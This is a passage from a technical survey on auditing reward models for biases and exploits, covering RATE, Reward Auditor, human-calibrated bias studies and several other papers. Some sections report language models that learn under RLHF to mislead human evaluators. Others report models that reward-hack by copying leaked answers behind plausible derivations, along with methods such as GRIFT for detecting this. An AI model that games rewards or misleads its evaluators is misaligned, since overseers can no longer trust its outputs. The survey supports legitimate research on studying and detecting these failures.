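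RATE has a different error when each rewrite adds polish worth $c$ points, because the twice-rewritten version then gains $c$ more than the version rewritten once. RATE underestimates the attribute's effect by $c$ for responses that started without the attribute and overestimates it by $c$ for those that started with it. These errors cancel in the overall average only when the two groups are the same size. With the 80 paragraphs and 20 lists, the estimate would be too low by $0.6c$.

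Auditors can look for disturbances of this kind by rewriting responses twice, first to change the attribute and then to restore it, and comparing the new scores with the originals. Both sets of responses have the same attribute, so any shift in the scores must come from other changes. Reber and colleagues found such a shift when they rewrote the sentiment of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. The comparison doesn't show whether these other changes cancel out.

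### How RATE performed

Testing an estimator requires a case with a known answer. Reber and colleagues made one from film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. They estimated how much beginning with a vowel affected the scores from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a widely used reward model. The true effect should be close to zero, because there is no evident reason for the first letter to change a reward model's score.

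One review that began with a vowel and contained typos scored $-7.6$. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to $-5.6$. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the score stayed at $-5.6$. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that the vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites suggests no effect. Across the dataset, as the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and the plain difference in group averages both became more negative, while the estimate from RATE, which compares the two rewrites, stayed near zero.

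Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model to measure whether longer reviews scored higher. The researchers varied the data until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The difference in average score between long and short reviews closely followed this artificial correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

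A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM with data from HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated for helpfulness, complexity and other qualities. RATE's estimate stayed almost constant as the researchers strengthened the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments because the researchers expected a positive effect but had no independent figure for its size. The result therefore shows that the estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate.

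On several leading reward models, comparing group averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They also examined a successor to FsfairX whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and the changes may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

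These findings depend on how the rewriter interpreted "longer". One original answer was a rough list of the advantages of solid-state drives. The longer version had tidier formatting and fuller explanations, and its ArmoRM score rose from 0.134 to 0.174. When the rewriter shortened that version, it kept the tidy formatting, and the score was 0.163. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than the longer version and the original, reduces the estimated effect of length from 0.040 to 0.010, but even this smaller difference reflects added explanation as well as added length. To measure the effect of padding alone, an auditor would have to ask the rewriter to add words without adding content.

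Cost is not much of an obstacle. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

### Testing many edits at once

RATE estimates how many points an attribute adds. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a reward model keeps its preferences when prompts and responses vary in ordinary ways. The method starts with pairs in which one response is known to be better and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compute $M$, the model's confidence in the better one. It then edits the pair, computes the new confidence $M'$, and records the fall $\Delta = M - M'$.

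To decide whether an average fall could be due to chance, Reward Auditor uses a paired permutation test. If the edit made no systematic difference, a fall of 0.03 on some pair would be as likely as a rise of 0.03. The test therefore flips the sign of each $\Delta$ at random, recalculates the test statistic (the average fall divided by its standard error), and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of these random results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

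$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 repetitions match or exceed the real result, $p$ is 0.01. The test doesn't assume that the falls are normally distributed, which is useful because Zang and colleagues found that they often aren't.

A p-value is a poor measure of how large the change is, so Reward Auditor also reports an effect size, Cohen's $d$, which is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. A model fails only if the result is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the auditor chooses. Cohen's $d$ measures how consistent a change is, so a tiny fall that is almost the same on every pair can have a large $d$.

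Zang and colleagues apply ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt by adding emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five change the responses by substituting synonyms, expanding the text, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or both translating and restructuring it.

If ten tests are independent and none of the edits has any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level is about 40 per cent. Ten such tests on each of 26 reward models would produce 13 false alarms on average.

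The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports. It sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k / L$. The auditor reports the first $k$ results. Suppose the four smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. The auditor reports three effects, where an uncorrected test would have reported four. Reward Auditor uses a version that divides each limit by the estimated probability that the edit has no effect. If half the response edits seem to have no effect, the limits for all response edits double, which makes real effects among them easier to detect.

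Zang and colleagues ran the audit on 26 reward models, using the chat section of RM-Bench. They report that 80.7 per cent failed under at least one edit, which would be 21 models, although their results table marks significant falls for 22. Translation lowered confidence significantly in 22 models, synonyms in 20, a meaningless web link appended to the prompt in 13, and emphasis marks in only 2. Far fewer models showed significant falls on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

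The results for synonyms and translation are also the hardest to interpret. Zang and colleagues describe response edits as producing "semantically equivalent" text, but elsewhere write that these two edits "alter the semantic core of the response". If a synonym changes the meaning of an answer, lower confidence may be correct.

The test's design also causes it to miss some flaws. In the formal definition, an edit applies to both responses in a pair. If a reward model gave two extra points to anything in Markdown, both scores would rise by two, the difference and the confidence would stay the same, and the test would not detect the bias. A model that gave every response the same score would pass all ten tests, because its confidence would always be 50 per cent. Only falls in confidence count as failures, so the test ignores increases of any size. For one Skywork model, adding Markdown structure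 to the responses gave an effect size of $-0.489$, a rise in confidence larger than many of the falls that counted as failures.

To see whether failures matter in training, the researchers chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies on each, one in ordinary conditions and one with perturbed prompts and responses, and asked GPT-4o which policy gave better answers. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its perturbed policy did against the ordinary one, with a rank correlation of $-0.881$. The change in the reward models' accuracy after the edits correlated with the same outcome at only $-0.261$. The result is encouraging, but it rests on ten models, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to strengthen a correlation. Perturbed training used the same kinds of edit as the audit, so the result provides no evidence about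 other exploits.

### Comparing reward models with people

An edit can change how good an answer is. A list may be easier to follow than a paragraph, so a higher score for the list is not necessarily a mistake. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to judge the edited responses too.

The study covered five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, it used 100 queries and the double-rewrite method to make pairs of responses, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. Four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, scored the same pairs.

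The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority. A model and the human majority can have the same skew rate and still disagree on every pair. If people prefer the flattering answer in 50 of 100 pairs and a model prefers it in only the other 50, both have a skew rate of 50 per cent, but the model's miscalibration rate is 100 per cent.

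Averaged over the five features, the models scored the exaggerated version higher in more than 60 per cent of cases and disagreed with people in 39.4 per cent, but the results varied widely by feature. Reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5 per cent of the time, the most extreme preference that Bharadwaj and colleagues quote, yet disagreed with people in only about 15 per cent of pairs, because people liked the lists too. Without the human judgements, an auditor would probably have listed structure as the worst bias. The longer version scored higher in 60.1 per cent of cases. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. For sycophancy, their skew was close to the human rate, but they still disagreed with people in about 40 per cent of cases.

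The researchers searched 2,500 training pairs for a source of these preferences. When only one response in a pair had list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of $+0.36$ with the reward model's choices and $-0.12$ with people's choices. This fits the idea that reward models exaggerate small imbalances in their training data, but comparing correlations doesn't establish it.

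They also trained the models on new pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always the worse one. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent because the training discouraged lists that people had liked.

High miscalibration doesn't always mean that the reward model is wrong. When people are nearly indifferent between two versions, the majority vote is close to random, so any model will disagree with it about half the time. The sample size also limits precision. With 100 queries for a single model, a skew rate of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

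More recently, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured five high-quality reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. They also found biases related to the styles of particular language models and to the order of answers. These results are consistent with RATE's finding on length, since a simple comparison of averages can exaggerate a real bias.

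### What one to three pairs can show

The perturbation diagnostic is easy to automate, but a ready-made tool may come with very few test cases. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining reward models that includes a detector for five biases. The detector's default tests contain three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. It reports Cohen's $d$, here the average score change divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

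| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | $-1.13$ | $-0.02$ |
| Confidence | 2 | $-2.08$ | $+2.40$ |
| Formatting | 2 | $-0.95$ | $+0.91$ |
| Sycophancy | 2 | $-5.82$ | $-11.92$ |
| Repetition | 1 | infinite | infinite |

A $d$ of 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but with two pairs, $d$ depends mostly on how similar the two changes are. Changes of 1.0 and 1.2 points give a $d$ of about 7.8, while changes of 0.2 and 2.0 points, which have the same average of 1.1, give a $d$ of less than 0.9. With one pair there is no spread, so the calculation divides by zero, and even a change of a thousandth of a point would give an infinite effect.

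The results in the table come from too few pairs to reach the 5 per cent level on a one-sided permutation test, which needs at least five. Three pairs allow only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value is at least $1/8$, or 0.125, even if all three scores change in the same direction. The minimum is 0.25 with two pairs and 0.5 with one.

Nadaf says the infinite values are artefacts, describes the default tests as diagnostic rather than statistical, and recommends at least 30 pairs per bias with confidence intervals. Skywork seems to penalise a confident tone and ArmoRM seems to reward it, but until someone runs that larger test, the evidence for this contrast comes from two pairs.

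The sycophancy test compares an honest correction with flattering agreement on a false claim, so the two responses differ in accuracy as well as flattery. Adding more pairs of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for flattery and subtracts 3 points for the false claim. The sycophantic answer scores 2.5 points lower, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model penalizes flattery.

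### Why the edits stay near the surface

An auditor wants to compare the change in the score with the change that should have happened. Write $\Delta R$ for the change in the reward model's score after an edit and $\Delta R^*$ for the change that a perfect reward model would give. The error is

$$\Delta R - \Delta R^*.$$

If the edit leaves the true quality of the response unchanged, $\Delta R^*$ is zero and any systematic change in the score is an error. The main advantage of surface edits is that the auditor can detect this error without knowing how good the response was, or even whether it was correct. Moving a paragraph break or replacing "big" with "large" usually makes no difference to the reader, and in those cases the score should stay the same.

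Even edits that seem superficial can change the substance of a response. In one RATE example, an answer listed what a criminal justice degree could offer. The rewriter made the sentiment negative by listing what the degree could not offer, and ArmoRM's score dropped from 0.107 to 0.039. In another, vegetables that had been "popular choices" became "unpopular choices", and the score fell from 0.109 to 0.090. The scores recovered when the second rewrite made the sentiment positive again. Rewriting twice can't separate sentiment from accuracy in these cases, because both change in each rewrite.

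When an edit makes a correct answer wrong, the score should fall. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol a healthy adult can safely take in a day, and the auditor changes the answer from 4 grams to 14 grams, a dangerous overdose. The score falls by 0.3 points. That is the right direction, but on the Bradley-Terry scale a 0.3-point gap corresponds to a predicted chance of only 57 per cent that an annotator would choose the safe answer. If 99 of 100 doctors would choose it, the score should have fallen by about 4.6 points.

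That figure applies only to this error. If an edit gets a minor historical date wrong and 60 of 100 experts notice and prefer the correct version, the right difference is 0.4 points. The auditor would therefore need expert judgements for each type of error, and perhaps for each prompt. The HelpSteer experiment had the same problem. RATE could estimate how much helpfulness raised ArmoRM's score, but nobody could say whether the increase was large enough.

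Human votes like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected are a rough substitute for $\Delta R^*$, but only for differences that the voters notice. If an edit replaces a real legal case with an invented one and the voters don't look it up, they may see no reason to prefer either version. A reward model that gives both versions the same score would then appear to agree fully with people.

The rewriting step is also harder when RATE is applied to correctness. A language model can remove a list and put it back without knowing anything about the subject, but here it would have to introduce an error and then correct it in a separate request. If it doesn't know the right dose or the real case, the second rewrite may contain a different error, and the auditor would be comparing two wrong answers while believing one was right.

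## Wrong answers and illegitimate methods that score well

High-scoring errors are easiest to study in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Developers in these fields often train reward models on solutions marked correct or incorrect instead of on comparisons, so that the score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. Both kinds still miss a good deal of bad reasoning, although training directly on correctness might be expected to make them better at detecting it than reward models trained on people's preferences.

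### Scoring a solution without its question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models depend on the question. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, altered the question or the solution, and measured the absolute change in score. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed them more, and deleting everything except the final answer changed them even more. Pairing a solution with a different question had a moderate effect, while replacing the numbers in the question with random ones had a large effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

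The researchers also used the altered inputs for best-of-$n$ sampling. The reward model was given the right question, no question or the wrong question, and chose among solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four sets of problems.

| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
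| Llama outcome model, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8B, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

The Skywork row is hard to interpret because selection added only about two points in the first place. With the Llama outcome model, selection added 10.4 points when the model had the question and 7.4 when it didn't, so about 70 per cent of the benefit remained. The benefit disappeared when the model was given the wrong question.

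The evidence supports only part of Xu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models score solutions on whether they are coherent, not on whether they follow from the question. A solution usually repeats the numbers and conditions of its problem, so a model can recover much of the question from the solution. If the numbers in a question change while the solution stays the same, the solution is normally wrong, so a perfect reward model would change its score too. The large effects of altered numbers and mismatched questions are therefore evidence that the models use the question when the input includes it.

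A model that mainly rewards coherence could still give a subtler misreading a high score. Suppose a shop sells pens at £2 each and gives away every third pen, and the question asks what nine pens cost. The right answer is £12. A solution that ignores the offer and computes $9 \times 2 = 18$ is still coherent. The study did not test small omissions like this one.

A regression on surface features would miss the error because the wrong solution can have as many words, steps and equations as the right one. Rewording the solution or adding headings wouldn't help either, because both versions would contain the same mistake and should get the same score. The auditor can instead remove the free-pen offer from the question, which makes £18 the correct answer and should raise the score sharply. If the score barely changes, the reward model isn't accounting for the offer.

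### False steps with high scores

Process reward models can also give high scores to steps that are plainly impossible. In an example from *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025), a solution introduced the constraint $5 \le x \le -5$, which no number satisfies. The step scored 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the solution ended in a wrong answer. Cases with a highly scored false step made up 49.5 per cent of all errors in the paper's experiments.

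The impossible constraint $5 \le x \le -5$ contains the same symbols as the possible constraint $-5 \le x \le 5$, so any count of characters, numbers or signs gives the same result for both. Testing whether the score changes when the step is rewritten in words would also miss the fault, because the step would still be impossible and an unchanged score would count as a pass. To expose the fault, someone has to check the mathematics of each step and compare the result with its score. An auditor can reduce this work by swapping the two limits in correct steps and measuring how far the score falls.

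Song and colleagues nevertheless blame features unrelated to correctness, such as style, step length and common expressions. They argue that annotators tended to give higher marks to steps with these features and that the reward model learned to do the same. To find these features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the reward model's internal states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each state as a combination of many candidate features, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive. They then looked for features whose activity differed between false steps with high scores and all other steps.

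For each selected feature $Z$, they set its activity to different values $z$, recorded the resulting scores, and averaged them according to how common each value was:

$$\hat R(x) = \sum_z R(x; Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Suppose a step scores 0.95 when the feature is strong and 0.75 when it is absent, and the feature is strong in 30 per cent of steps and absent in the rest. The adjusted score is $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.81$, whether or not this step has the feature.

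Using the adjusted scores to guide the search for solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3 to 60.2 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.9 to 79.5 per cent on GSM8K. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the selected features carry some relevant information.

They explain only a small part of the problem. In the paper's main example, the score of a step that confused a triangle's area with its perimeter fell from 0.813 to 0.618, but the average fall for highly scored false steps was only about 0.04. A fall of 0.04 would lower the impossible constraint's score from 0.973 to about 0.93. It is also unclear whether the selected features represent style. A feature could differ between the two groups because it marks difficult topics, where false steps are more common, or because it is active whenever scores are high.

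### Answers that persuade the labellers

In these examples, an auditor who checks the mathematics can see that the score is wrong. Wrong scores are much harder to detect when the people who supply the reference judgements make the same mistake as the reward model.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. Both tasks have fairly reliable answers, because three to five readers without a time limit had settled each QuALITY answer and APPS has an average of 34 tests per problem.

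The researchers trained the models on rewards that imitate human judgement. For QuALITY, they used one reward model built from people's verdicts on arguments and another built from preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. For APPS, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because people judging programs in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

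They then recruited 35 people to judge QuALITY answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The last two columns of the table show how often they accepted wrong outputs on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
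|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY | Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS | Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

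The study became a standard example of RLHF teaching models to mislead, but later work has weakened it considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for QuALITY received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so they couldn't check whether an answer was correct. The code also cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before giving them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer, so in most cases the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly.

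Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs suggests that the choice of language model or prompt mattered too. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

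Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. For APPS, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model after fixing this. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately because real evaluators also work with limited information, although the original paper does not mention the missing stories. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that the study measured how strongly ordinary training does so. The published effect sizes are no longer good evidence on that question, but the QuALITY setup remains a clear example of a reward model that can assess how convincing an argument sounds but cannot check it.

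### When the labels contain the error

Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring how often its preferences match human choices not used in training. Suppose annotators compare a persuasive wrong answer with a plain correct one and choose the wrong one in 65 of 100 such pairs. A reward model that fits these choices scores the wrong answer $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ points higher. On new pairs of the same kind, it matches the annotators' choices 65 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible if the pairs are otherwise alike. A reward model that always preferred the correct answer would match only 35 per cent of the time, so the worse model would score higher on this check.

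Adding annotators makes the reference worse. If three people judge each pair independently, the majority chooses the wrong answer about 72 per cent of the time. A majority vote like the one Bharadwaj and colleagues used does not protect against an error that most people miss.

The APPS experiment measured this problem directly. The reward based on the two easiest tests correlated at 0.59 with the human evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between one evaluator and another. True correctness, measured by all the tests, correlated with them at only 0.49. An auditor who used human agreement as the standard would therefore have preferred the two easiest tests to the full set.

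Ordinary preference data also contains evidence of such errors. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimising against preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

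Neither surface test can correct for this. A regression that measures quality by the annotators' ratings counts persuasiveness as quality, so the persuasive errors leave no unusual residuals. A quality-preserving edit leaves the false claim in both versions. Replacing the false claim with the true one doesn't help either if similar annotators decide which version is better.

The auditor needs evidence from outside the labelling process. One way to get it is to give qualified people a sample of the preference pairs, the full source material and as much time as they need, then count how many of the original choices they reverse. If they reverse 30 of 200, about 15 per cent of the labels are doubtful, and the auditor can examine what the reversed pairs have in common. The auditor can also check what information the annotators and the reward model were given. Reading the code was enough to show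 that the QuALITY reward models could not check an argument against the story.

### Right answers reached through a loophole

An illegitimate method can also produce a correct answer. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* by training language models on tasks with known loopholes. In the mathematics task, each prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, so the model could copy it and write a plausible derivation that ended with it. The coding task had a similar leak, and the logic task, AR-LSAT, was multiple choice, so the model could guess.

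The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, not from a learned reward model. After training with leaked answers, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 67.9 per cent of the mathematics problems correctly when the leaked answer was present, but only 5.7 per cent counted as genuine solutions. The same model trained without leaks reached 48.4 per cent.

A learned reward model that scores the whole response would be open to the same problem. Its score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the response, so if a policy could produce the same derivation either by solving the problem or by working backwards from the leaked answer, both would get the same score. No regression or edit applied to that score can separate the two cases, because they differ only in how the policy produced the text.

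To find exploiting responses in the mathematics and coding tasks, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and ran the model again. They counted a response as genuine if the model was right whichever hint it got, and as exploiting if it was right only with the correct hint. For the logic task, they asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning was sound. They then compared simple counts for the two groups. Each cell below gives the figure for exploiting responses first, then the figure for genuine ones.

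| Task and training step | Responses | Characters | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 226 / 32 | 2,382 / 2,263 | 441 / 431 | 56.4 / 54.6 |
| Logic, step 10 | 201 / 47 | 2,223 / 2,171 | 410 / 394 | 51.7 / 50.4 |
| Mathematics, step 5 | 109 / 261 | 1,538 / 1,461 | 299 / 288 | 32.5 / 29.5 |
| Mathematics, step 10 | 69 / 325 | 1,417 / 1,496 | 282 / 292 | 26.6 / 28.2 |

The word counts differ by 2 to 4 per cent. In mathematics, exploiting responses were 77 characters longer on average at step 5 and 79 characters shorter at step 10. A regression on length would find almost no difference, but these are averages of three related measures, so they don't rule out other differences in wording.

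The researchers' own method, GRIFT, looks inside the policy. For each response, it calculates how a small set of added parameters $\phi$ would have to change to make that response more likely:

$$\tilde g(x,y) = \nabla_\phi\Big(-\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token. GRIFT compresses this gradient into 1,024 numbers, the "fingerprint" of the response, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model reads 16 responses from each cluster to decide which cluster is mostly exploiting. The idea is that copying an answer and deriving it involve different computations, even when the resulting texts look alike.

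The reported F1 scores combine the share of flagged responses that are correct detections with the share of all targets that the method finds. GRIFT scored about 0.8 on logic and coding. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to test how early the model can give the rewarded answer, scored about 0.6 on both. A language model that read the responses and looked for cheating scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on coding, but it was a fairly modest model and a better one might score higher.

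F1 depends heavily on how common each kind of response is. In a sample with 226 exploiting and 32 genuine responses, like the one at step 5 of the logic task, flagging every response as an exploit would give an F1 of 0.93. On mathematics, GRIFT's score was 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 and 0.67 at step 15, but fell to 0.16 at step 20, when more than 90 per cent of responses were exploits. The clustering tends to make groups of similar size, so it fails when nearly all responses are of one kind. An auditor who first examined the policy at the end of training could therefore get a poor result when exploits were most common.

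GRIFT's use in cleaning training data is better evidence for the method. The researchers stopped training at step 10, before exploits became dominant, and used GRIFT to choose which correct answers to continue training on. Of the mathematics responses GRIFT chose, 88 per cent passed the changed-hint test, compared with 71 per cent of those TRACE chose. Genuine accuracy rose from 30.5 to 37.1 per cent with GRIFT, compared with 32.0 per cent for random selection and 35.0 per cent for TRACE. This is an improvement, but well below the 48.4 per cent from training without leaks.

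The changed-hint test still gives more direct evidence when an auditor knows or suspects the loophole. Reading the responses is a poor substitute. On coding, GPT-5.3 judged 94 to 100 per cent of the sampled responses in the better cluster to be genuine, while the changed-hint test gave 55 to 59 per cent. GRIFT can work when the loophole is unknown, but it needs the policy's parameters, which an outside auditor often won't have.

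### Traces in the text

Some faults of this kind change the text in ways that a longer list of features would catch. In Wen and colleagues' coding task, incorrect programs written after training had fewer helper functions (small reusable pieces of code) and more complicated control flow than earlier incorrect programs, and an auditor could count both. In the QuALITY reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of their answers, which is easy to detect.

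These traces don't carry over from one task to another. The misleading QuALITY arguments were about stories, so they had no helper functions to count. They contained invented statistics, selective quotations and subtle errors about causes. Counting quotations would not separate the selective ones from the honest ones. Even within coding, the fault itself may not cause the trace. Chandna and colleagues point out that the experiment limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code whether or not it misled anyone. With a higher limit, wrong programs might no longer show the trace.

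Traces can also change during training, as the mathematics results for exploiting responses suggest. At steps 5 and 10, exploiting and genuine responses differ in average length by nearly 80 characters, but in opposite directions. If an auditor pools the two steps, the averages are about 1,491 characters for exploiting responses and 1,480 for genuine ones, a difference of only 11. Penalising a trace can also remove it without removing the fault. For example, a policy that loses reward for writing programs without helper functions can add helper functions and keep the bug.

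Automated searches can find some features that nobody thought to list, including hallucinated content, and some exploits appear only when a particular trigger is present. But an auditor can't tell whether a feature marks a fault or just a style until someone has established by other means which responses are faulty. Those labels already identify the faulty responses among the ones they cover, so the feature is useful for finding similar faults in unlabelled responses, provided they come from the same task and a similar stage of training.

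## Exploits that are rare, conditional or outside the audit data

A regression and a perturbation test can both miss an exploit as simple as one extra sentence because of where it occurs. The exploit may raise the score on only one kind of prompt, so its effect is small when averaged over all prompts. It may appear in too few audit responses to noticeably affect the results. Or it may depend on text unlike anything in the audit distribution, so the auditor has no relevant scores to analyse.

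### Effects that cancel in the average

Suppose an auditor adds a reassuring but empty closing sentence to answers on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are medical. The sentence raises the score by 2 points on the medical prompts and lowers it by 0.2 points on the others. The average effect is

$$0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times (-0.2) = +0.02.$$

The individual changes have a standard deviation of about 0.66, which gives the average a standard error of about 0.021. That is too large for the auditor to tell the effect from zero. About 8,500 prompts would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but even then the auditor would correctly report that the average bias is negligible.

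The formula for the optimal policy applies to each prompt separately and doesn't depend on that average, so a policy that can recognise medical questions can learn to add the sentence only where it raises the reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, optimal training multiplies the odds of the sentence by $e^{4} \approx 55$ on medical prompts and by $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$ on the rest. If the reference policy adds it to 5 per cent of all answers, the optimal policy adds it to 74 per cent of medical answers and 3 per cent of the others.

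In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found this kind of cancellation in real reward models. They used StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same short text, and counted how often each model scored the anti-stereotypical one higher. The results for one popular Skywork model look neutral only when the categories are combined.

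| Category | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | $-0.560$ | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | $-0.315$ | 42% |
| Race | 976 | $+0.289$ | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | $+0.416$ | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | $-0.037$ | 49% |

The direction of the bias also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the overall log-odds of another model, InternLM2-7B, went from $+0.373$ to $-0.220$. An audit with a single prompt template could therefore have found bias in either direction.

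The effect of an edit can also depend on the response. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a Skywork model scored identical responses under two prompts that differed only in the race mentioned. Responses that a language model had written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the "black" one. For responses written for the "black" prompt, the difference was 0.153. Averaging over several kinds of edit can also hide differences between them. According to *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a set of favourable cues had almost no average effect on language models acting as judges, although one type of cue clearly raised scores and two others lowered them.

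### Five reward models in *One Bias After Another*

Surface tests are still worth running, because they can find many biases in strong reward models. Fein and colleagues found persistent length bias, sycophancy and overconfidence in five reward models. Four were recent, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the fifth was an older one built on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers gave the models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and the same correct answer stretched to about 477. The DeBERTa model preferred the short correct answer to the wrong one 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance, but preferred the long correct answer 83.7 per cent of the time. An AllenAI model had the opposite bias, preferring the short correct answer to the wrong one 81.2 per cent of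 the time and the long correct answer 56.2 per cent of the time. Its developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. The models also preferred a correct answer to a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

The study also found a sensitivity to answer position, which researchers already knew from language models but had not examined in reward models. The size of the effect varies greatly between datasets. When a question listed the possible answers in a sentence, one Skywork model's accuracy on GSM8K differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, the difference was 0.0, so an auditor who used only BigBench would have missed this bias.

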